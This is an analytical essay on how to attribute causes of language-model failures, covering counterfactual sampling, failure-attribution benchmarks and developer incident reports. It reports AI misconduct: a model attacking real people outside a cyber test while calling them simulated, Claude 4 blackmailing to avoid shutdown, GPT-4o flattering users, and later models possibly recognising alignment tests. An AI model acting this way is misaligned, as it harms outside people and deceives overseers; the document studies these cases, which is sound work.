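### Rerunning an answer with the same random numbers

At higher temperatures, a rerun normally draws new random numbers. This is the right way to estimate a failure rate, but a user may want to know how a single change would have affected one particular answer. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes the change and reuses the original random numbers.

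Their sampler draws a random number g for every token in the vocabulary from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of:

log(probability of the token) + g

This procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. To find the counterfactual text, the program keeps every g, recalculates the probabilities after the change, and picks again. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step. Reusing only the starting seed isn't enough, because the changed text may have a different number of tokens, and the random numbers would then no longer line up.

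In one illustration, a model says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and draws new random numbers, the model thanks the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it says that purple is the color of lavender. In 4,000 tests on real prompts, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original on average. Still, deleting just the word "trusty" from the description of a ship changed the fate of its captain in the story's last sentence.

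The method can also reveal effects that don't show up in overall figures. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They changed the sex in each record and regenerated what followed with the same random numbers. Income stayed the same or fell in most records changed from male to female, and stayed the same or rose in most records changed from female to male.

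#### Why the choice of sampler matters

Samplers that match the model's probabilities exactly can still differ in what they would have output if those probabilities had been different. Suppose the medicine assistant can cite a real study, cite an invented one or admit that it knows of none. Adding a line to the prompt that asks for well-known studies would change the probabilities as follows.

| Choice | Without the line | With the line |
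|---|---|---|
| real study | 20% | 60% |
| invented study | 40% | 20% |
| admits ignorance | 40% | 20% |

Another common sampler lays the choices end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number, and picks the choice on which it falls. In the order shown, the assistant invents a study without the line if the number is between 0.2 and 0.6. With the line, all of those numbers fall on a real study, so the line would have prevented every failure. (It would also have produced new failures for numbers between 0.6 and 0.8.)

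If "invented study" came first in the list, the assistant would invent a study for numbers between 0 and 0.4 without the line and between 0 and 0.2 with it, so the line would have prevented only half the failures. With the Gumbel-max trick, the line would also have prevented half, because the trick keeps the original choice unless the change makes some other choice relatively more likely.

All three versions have failure rates of 40% and 20%, so no number of ordinary tests could distinguish them. Yet they give probabilities of necessity from 50% to 100%, the full range these rates allow. If the developer knows which sampler the service used and has recorded its random numbers, the rerun shows what that program would have done. But the result may depend on the order of a list, which is probably not what a user has in mind when asking whether the prompt caused the failure.

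*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers random numbers that could have produced a text when nobody recorded the original ones. Many sets of numbers could usually have produced the same text, so the result is a range of possible counterfactual texts.

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that the Gumbel-max method favors the original tokens even when their meaning has changed. In their example, a player in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear becomes a lion and option 2 now means facing it, the method makes facing the lion more likely. They propose preserving the meaning of the choice instead of the token, which in this case means preserving the player's caution. That gives a more sensible answer for the game, but somebody has to decide which features of the choice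 matter.

### Replays of a security incident

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge when some of them acted against real people and organizations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of them came from its own model Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times. The same model therefore acted against outside targets in about one run in five on the same task.

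In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project while stating that the person was a simulated part of the exercise. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI announced a follow-up investigation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents the technical results. One aim of the investigation was to find out whether the mistaken statements about the target explained the attack.

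The investigators returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps, and they edited this summary to include statements indicating that the target was a real person or that the internet connection was real. They tested nine different numbers of statements, from 0 to 16, and ran the model 25 times for each. A simulator with no internet access supplied the tool responses.

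The statements did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 runs, which suggests a true rate of at least about 86%. In separate tests, where the investigators only asked it about the situation, about four statements were enough for it to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the investigators added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

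These runs show only whether the model continued an attack it had already planned. The original summary used misleading words such as "persona" for real people, and the investigators replaced these with neutral words in every run. The model attacked anyway, so it did not need the misleading words to continue from that point. Those words may have helped start the attack, but the replays include no comparison that would show this.

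#### Comparing models

Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same edited summaries to other models. Most of them also attacked in cases where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked. The researchers then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

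| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but OpenAI's got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached its text limit before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

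Unlike changing the summary, changing the model affects more than one stage, because the models differ in both their data and their training. The investigators had no details of either. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish the task, but they call their evidence for this indirect.

Anthropic's later models may have behaved better because they recognized the test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the new scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra said its tools' responses were fabricated,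 so its 32% may not predict what it would do on the real internet.

### Which agent and which step

A task that several agents share can fail after dozens of steps, and developers want to know which agent and which step to blame. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues made this a standard research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed tasks, each labeled by experts with one responsible agent and one decisive error. A language model has to identify both from the log.

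The original results were poor. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites accuracies for finding the right step of 25.5% on the benchmark's systems that an algorithm assembled and 8.8% on those that people designed. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since reported higher accuracies for two methods that both use Opus 5.

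| Method | Part of the benchmark | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| going through the log step by step | assembled by an algorithm | 42.4% | 54.4% |
| going through the log step by step | designed by people | 25.9% | 58.6% |
| influence graphs | assembled by an algorithm | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| influence graphs | designed by people | 29.3% | 63.8% |

These scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *ReCast* (2026) gives the usual definition. A step is a decisive error if correcting it and rerunning the task from there would produce a success, and the root cause is the earliest such step. The paper calls the root cause "unique by definition", but it is unique only because the definition picks the earliest decisive error. When a failure required two errors, both are decisive, and the rule assigns all the blame to the first.

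When either of two errors would have caused the failure on its own, neither is decisive. *DCFA* (2026) handles such cases by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has further rules for cases where several repairs seem to work, and favors the step that introduced an error over later steps that passed it on. These rules are conventions, like those for dividing a joint effect into shares. They give a single answer, but they don't show that the failure had only one cause.

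Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists labeled 289 logs independently, and their answers differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to begin with a web search blamed a different step from an analyst who thought it acceptable to begin by writing code. The paper concludes that language models are better at identifying these steps than their scores suggest, because benchmarks count reasonable answers as wrong.

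Other scores may be too high. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures in simulated airline and retail customer service, where the final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. They replayed the agent's actions to find the first one after which success was no longer possible, and found such a step in only 66 cases, or 11%. In the other cases the agent stopped too soon, and the failure is labeled at the point where it stopped, which is nearly always the end. Always choosing the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance.

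*Who&When Pro* creates failures with a known cause by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. This has produced 12,326 failed runs. It establishes that the inserted error contributed to the failure, though the agent may also have contributed by not noticing and correcting it. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

#### Reruns need a control

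Correcting a step and rerunning the task can also give misleading results, because every later step is rerun too and may turn out differently. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at its last step 40% of the time, by chance. If a developer takes a run that failed this way, rewrites a harmless early step and continues from there, the task will succeed 60% of the time, making the early step look like the cause.

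The developer therefore also needs to rerun the task from the same point without the correction and compare the two success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* includes a rule for handling this problem, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids full reruns partly because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons.

Correctly identifying which agent made the decisive error, and at which step, narrows the search within the inference stage, but it doesn't divide the blame among data, training and inference. If the third agent made the error at step 12, the cause may have been its prompt, a misleading result from a tool, or something in its weights.

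### A remedy is not the only cause

When a change to the prompt stops a failure, the test shows only that changing the prompt can prevent the failure. People often wrongly conclude that the prompt was at fault and the model was not.

In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 attacked every time when the summary contained all 16 statements. Adding the instruction not to attack prevented 88% of these attacks, and using Opus 5.5 instead of Mythos 5 prevented all of them. The two fractions add up to 188%, for the same reason that the fractions for smoking and asbestos add up to 170%. Most of the attacks needed both Mythos 5's weights and the absence of the instruction, so someone who tested only the instruction could not rule out the weights as a cause.

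The original incident had other possible remedies. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and that the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Cyber Daily, AISI also said that it had set up the task incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the attack on a real person, whatever the model's weights. It would have been an excellent precaution, but it would not have changed how Mythos 5 responds to such a task.

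Failed remedies can mislead in the opposite direction, because a test that finds no effect rules out only the change the tester made. Sixteen true statements about the target made no difference, but one more section in the same summary stopped most of the attacks. Someone who saw only the first result might decide that the prompt was irrelevant and the weights were entirely to blame.

It also matters whether the tester removes or adds something. If failures began after an operator added a line to the prompt, deleting that line tests a suspected cause. Writing a new line that forbids the failure tests a remedy, which may work even if the original prompt contained no mistake. In scoring diagnoses of failed agents, *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for naming a change that works, and notes that this need not be the earliest cause.

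To find out how much the failure also depends on training or data, the tester has to try both prompts on a second set of weights that differs from the first in one known respect. Tice and colleagues did this by testing the same system prompt on models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered text. Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 can't replace such an experiment, because nobody outside Anthropic knows everything that differs between them.

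## What developers' incident reports have blamed

A developer can make comparisons that outsiders can't, because it knows how its models differ and can rerun or retrain them. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have published explanations after a model behaved badly in public or in tests. The causes blamed in six of these cases, from 2025 and 2026, range from server faults, which take few resources to test, to expectations that a model learned in pretraining, which take a great many.

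### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that the answers of Anthropic's model Claude had got worse. Anthropic, in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that ran it:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a version that could take in much longer texts.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave very unlikely tokens a high probability. Thai or Chinese characters could turn up in an English answer.
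- Late in August, new sampling code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic said the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". This is a claim about inference, so it can be tested by sending the same prompts to the same weights on a faulty server and a sound one. Anthropic did something close to this for the third bug, with a short program that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there only as a precaution, so the evidence for Sonnet 4 is much weaker.

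The published percentages measure how many requests were affected by a bug, not how many bad answers it caused. The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change misrouted more of them, and the figure reached 16% in the worst hour. This figure is p, the proportion exposed, in Levin's formula. The formula also requires the relative risk, which Anthropic did not publish. If a misrouted request was twice as likely to get a bad answer as a correctly routed one, the bug accounted for 14% of the bad answers in that hour. If it was ten times as likely, the bug accounted for 59%.

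The measured extent of the misrouting also depends on whether one counts requests or people. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users met the fault repeatedly while others never saw it. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different hardware. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic's engineers said the resulting mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause".

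In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying problem, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations, and removed the workaround. This exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. The sampler also used a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and with certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results.

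These failures therefore required both the faulty method and the removal of the workaround, so each cause has an attributable fraction of 100%. Replacing the approximate method with an exact one in July, while the workaround was still in place, would have seemed to make little difference. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on conditions that seemed irrelevant, such as whether a debugging tool was running, so one clean rerun was weak evidence that a server was working correctly.

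On September 9, Anthropic described two bugs in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and said both were fixed. Eight days later, its postmortem described three. The first account was accurate but incomplete, and the two fixes presumably did improve the answers, so a successful fix is poor evidence that nothing else is wrong.

### The decline of Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic again traced the complaints to three separate changes.

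The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten users' waits. The second was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well. The model therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more.

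Anthropic also wrote that its "inference layer" was unaffected, apparently meaning the servers. All three changes nevertheless belong to the inference stage.

Two unrelated changes made the second bug hard to find. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other was a change in how the tool displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. If they had compared sessions with and without the faulty code, they would have seen no difference in most of them and could easily have concluded that the code was harmless.

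The dates of the changes contain an experiment that Anthropic did not mention.

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning bug | Word-limit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | yes | no | no |
| March 26 to April 6 | yes | yes | no |
| April 7 to 9 | no | yes | no |
| April 10 to 15 | no | no | no |
| April 16 to 19 | no | no | yes |

The first four periods cover every combination of the lower effort and the reasoning bug, as a factorial experiment would. With a failure rate for each period, Anthropic could have estimated how much the two interacted. Lower effort might well have made the bug less harmful, because the model had less reasoning to lose, or more harmful, because the model depended more on the little it had.

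The estimate would have been rough. Users could choose their own effort level, the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and people may have used the tool for different tasks from week to week. The third period also lasted only about three days. Still, the estimate would have been more informative than the dates alone, which show that the causes overlapped but not what effect each one had.

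Anthropic did run an ablation on the word limit. Several weeks of tests before release had found no harm. During the investigation, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, the word limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line immediately. It didn't say how many evaluations it had run or how much their scores vary by chance, and with enough evaluations, one will show a small drop by chance. That explanation is less likely here because both models showed the same drop.

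Anthropic says the line did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes". Removing the line from the full prompt measures its effect when the other changes are present. To find out whether the combination mattered, Anthropic would also have to add the line to the old prompt. It may have done this, but it reported only the 3%.

Anthropic added the line because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. It could have addressed this through training, the prompt or the design of the tool, and it ended up using all three. So a tendency in one model's weights led Anthropic to change the prompt, which made that model and two others worse at coding. Opus 4.6 might not have had the problem if Opus 4.7 had been terser.

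### Grok's antisemitic posts

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on July 7 to code "upstream" of the chatbot had brought back some old instructions for 16 hours.

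xAI said it had used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The company emphasized that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

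Others offered different causes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to another prompt change, made the previous weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on July 8. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, blamed users, saying Grok had been too eager to comply with their prompts. But The Decoder noted that some of the antisemitic comments appeared without clear prompting.

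Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised, since developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute made a similar point about Grok's training on X posts. He also said that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers, so his explanation includes both training and inference.

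#### Two meanings of "independent"

xAI's phrase could mean that nobody changed the weights on July 7. That may well be true, and would explain why the behavior began so suddenly. It could also mean that the weights had nothing to do with the behavior, which doesn't follow. A condition that was the same on July 7 and July 8 can't explain the change between the two days, but the posts may still have needed it.

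The ablations don't settle this either, because xAI presumably ran them all on Grok. Removing the three lines and seeing the posts stop shows that the lines were necessary for Grok to produce the posts. Testing whether Grok's weights were also necessary requires putting the same lines in another model's prompt. The next table shows three invented sets of results, where the failure rate is the proportion of replies to a fixed set of X threads that are antisemitic.

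| Grok, without the lines | Grok, with the lines | Other model, without | Other model, with | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | the lines have the same effect on both models |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | the posts need both the lines and Grok's weights |
| 2% | 12% | 0% | 10% | the lines and the weights contribute separately |

xAI's ablations could give only the first two columns, and these are identical in the top two rows. In the first case, replacing Grok's weights with the other model's would have prevented nothing. In the second it would have prevented every such post, and so would removing the lines. Only an experiment that crosses models with prompts can distinguish the two.

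The ideal second model would differ from Grok in one known respect, such as having no X posts in its training data. xAI could build one, but it would be expensive. Anyone could test the three lines much more cheaply on another company's model, since xAI has published their wording. However, an outsider could not be sure of reproducing the rest of the prompt.

There is some informal evidence on both sides. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi wrote that by all reports the private version of Grok, used in a separate tab, had not behaved this way. If the two versions shared the same weights, this supports xAI, because only the instructions and context would have differed. But thezvi was also very confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had any such effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. That judgment was based on experience rather than a test, and it came before xAI named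 the other three lines.

Later comparisons of models don't show what the lines in the July prompt did. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League ranked Grok last and Claude first of six models at detecting antisemitism and other extremism, as Swindle reports in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (2026). But failing to recognize antisemitism is a different fault from producing it.

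Grok's behavior after the repair is also hard to interpret, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, a release planned before the incident. The prompt and the weights both changed within about two days, so either could explain a later improvement. Test results from before the incident would be more useful. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress asked whether xAI's tests before its May 14 and July 4 updates had given any warning.

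The May 14 date refers to an earlier incident, in which Grok questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In February 2025, an xAI engineer had likewise blamed an employee's change to the prompt after Grok refused to name Musk as a spreader of misinformation. Repeated incidents could mean that xAI had poor control over its prompts, that Grok's weights made it unusually easy to push into bad behavior, or both. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* predicts that concentrating on prompts instead of training data will change Grok's style but nothing fundamental.

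### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the sycophantic ChatGPT update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One change added a reward for answers that users would give a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

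This could happen even if the rewards simply add. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 3 points higher. Each new signal gets 15% of the total weight. With one new signal, the candid answer gains 0.85 points from the original reward and loses 0.45 to the new one, so it still scores higher. With both, it gains 0.70 and loses 0.90, so training favors the flattering answer, although neither new signal would have been enough to cause this alone.

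OpenAI reported no experiment that would show whether something like this happened. Its statement that each change looked beneficial is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy at the time. Each change might have made the model somewhat more flattering without anybody noticing, and the effects could have added up, without interacting, until users complained.

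The final trial with a small number of users wasn't much help, partly because it measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

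Testing the explanation might not require much new training. OpenAI says it tests many of its adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those test versions, it could run the same flattery test on them, the model from before the update and the combined model. With three changes, these would be five of the eight models in a full factorial experiment. OpenAI could then tell whether the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects, but to find out which changes interacted, it would also need the three versions with two changes each.

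Restoring the old model undid every change at once, so it could confirm that something in the update was to blame, but not which part. The stage at fault is also uncertain, because the possible causes span all three. The reward for a thumbs-up belongs to training, the fresher text to data, and ChatGPT's memory to inference, where it supplies information about the user. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

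### The goblins in GPT-5

A year later, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a more detailed investigation of a less serious fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI reported that use of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The first clue was that the habit was concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

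Neither percentage is Nerdy's share of the cause. Levin's formula implies that total goblin mentions would have fallen by 66% if responses to Nerdy users had mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate. This attributable fraction depends on how often the setting is used. It would have been 89% if 10% of responses had used Nerdy, even with the same model and the same two prompts.

OpenAI's investigation suggests that the remaining third of the mentions, which occurred without the Nerdy prompt, were part of the same problem. A training reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favor creature words. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, this reward scored those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. (The percentage isn't a share of the cause either, because it counts datasets.) As training went on, mentions also increased without the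 Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it.

Suppose removing the reward would have prevented 80% of the mentions in both groups. The reward's attributable fraction would be 80% and the setting's would still be 66%. These add up to 146% because many mentions would have needed both a model that had learned the habit and a prompt that brought it out.

The increase also looks quite different on the ratio and difference scales. If the rate rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, it would have grown tenfold in both groups, but by 9 percentage points with the prompt and only 0.09 points without it. So OpenAI's "nearly the same relative proportion" is compatible with a very strong interaction on the difference scale.

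OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other responses. It then used model-written answers as data for supervised fine-tuning, and found many examples that mentioned goblins in that data. This could have strengthened the habit. The explanation is plausible and fits what happened next. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

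But we would also expect mentions of creatures to grow equally with and without the prompt if some other part of training encouraged them everywhere. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the Nerdy reward and keep the rest the same. A second pair of runs, with and without creature words in the fine-tuning data, would show how much of the reward's effect passed through that data. OpenAI has instead removed the reward and filtered the data for future models. That is a sensible repair, but because it made both changes, those models' behavior won't show how much each one mattered.

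Another test of the reward would take far fewer resources. One could replace "goblin" with a dull word in a finished answer and score both versions. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. If the score hardly changed, the reward would have favored a playful style in general, and goblins would have become more common because they tended to appear in playful answers.

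GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction. Users can therefore measure the effect of the prompt, but not the effect of the reward.

### Blackmail by Claude 4

The last case comes from tests. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns both that somebody is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, resorted to blackmail. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), described three hypotheses that Anthropic had considered:

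- training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behavior;
- the behavior had generalized badly from other training, such as training on capabilities;
- the safety training had gaps, so in these situations the model fell back on what it had learned to expect in pretraining.

They now consider the third "largely responsible". Nearly all of Claude 4's training for helpfulness and harmlessness consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. They say the model therefore treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in such stories. It most likely learned this pattern from science fiction.

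This hypothesis names two causes. The expectations came from the pretraining data, and post-training failed to replace them. If both were necessary for the blackmail, each could be 100% responsible for it.

#### Repairs at two stages

The first group of experiments fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on additional data. The rates are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

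| Added fine-tuning data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| examples of the model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| similar examples, with more reasoning about values and ethics | about 3% |
| a larger set of these | about 1% |
| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice was the most surprising success, since it contained no situations in which the AI itself was tempted and needed only about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set above. Its quality mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

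In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, before some ordinary fine-tuning. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They describe the added training as improving the model's pretraining expectations, although the extra documents came after the original pretraining and replaced none of it.

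The better fine-tuning data prevented about 86% of the misaligned behavior in one experiment, and the documents prevented 71% of the blackmail in the other. These figures can't be added because the experiments used different starting models and tests. Even if both came from the same test, they would not be enough to identify a single source. Both repairs added good material without removing the science fiction, so neither experiment measured what would have happened without it.

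A repair at one stage can make up for a fault at another. Better stories might counteract bad expectations from pretraining or a bad incentive from later training equally well. The same is true of the fine-tuning data. The results do show that each repair works and that pretraining had not made the behavior permanent.

The documents also lacked a useful control. In an experiment with a smaller set of stories, the comparison model was not given the extra training step, so the models differed in both the amount of training and exposure to the stories. The amount of training could matter, because extra text of any kind had some effect in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Training the comparison model on neutral stories of the same length would have separated the effect of the stories' content from the effect of extra training.

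#### Evidence about the source

In one test that bears more directly on the source, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the idea that safety training had shaped how the model played Claude more than how it played other AI characters. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

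Kutasov and colleagues also tried to rule out the first two hypotheses. They trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning in environments designed to teach harmlessness. Misalignment fell during this training, even in the version that had received none of the special documents. They conclude that neither the safety training nor the other training was the source.

This is reasonable evidence for the first hypothesis, though it comes from a different model. It is weak evidence for the second, because the environments in this experiment all targeted harmlessness. If an environment for teaching coding or some other capability had encouraged the blackmail, an experiment without that environment would not have revealed it. The appropriate test is to train with and without the suspected environment. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic does this when it suspects a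 particular environment, but they report no such comparison for the original Claude 4 training.

Testing the claim about science fiction would require a model pretrained without stories about bad AI. Testing it together with the claim about the gap in safety training would require four models, pretrained with or without those stories and then safety-trained with or without examples of agents using tools. If the explanation is right, only the model trained with the stories and without the examples should blackmail people often.

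Tice and colleagues came closest to this when they filtered most discussion of AI out of a model's pretraining text, but most of the benefit was gone after post-training. Their models were far smaller than Claude and went through only one kind of post-training. The result doesn't confirm Anthropic's explanation, and it gives little reason to expect that removing the stories would have solved the problem.

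### The developers' interest in the answer

In the incidents that began suddenly, the developers blamed something that had recently changed. Recent changes are the right place to look for a quick repair, and engineers have records of them. But looking there makes developers more likely to blame prompts, servers and updates than anything that stayed the same, such as the pretraining text. Anthropic found the blackmail in a test and had no earlier version without the problem to go back to, and its investigation turned to training and data.

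The companies also benefit from some explanations more than others. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts, so it probably did not want to blame how it trained its models. Engineers could fix a fault in old code by removing it. In both of its reports on Claude's declining quality, Anthropic denied degrading its models on purpose, which some customers might suspect of a company short of computing power. When Anthropic attributes Claude's expectations about AI to science fiction, it places part of the blame on text that other people wrote.

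The explanations may still be true, and several embarrass the companies that gave them. OpenAI admitted overriding its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed faults that ordinary users noticed. Kutasov and colleagues blamed gaps in Anthropic's own safety training as well as the science fiction. Such admissions deserve more trust than statements that clear the speaker, but they too need a comparison to show that the admitted mistake caused the failure.

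Customers were less forgiving about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that some canceled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. One complained that the company had admitted the problem only on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic says the delay occurred because the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation and its tests did not reproduce the faults. Both accounts could be partly true, and the timing alone doesn't favor either.

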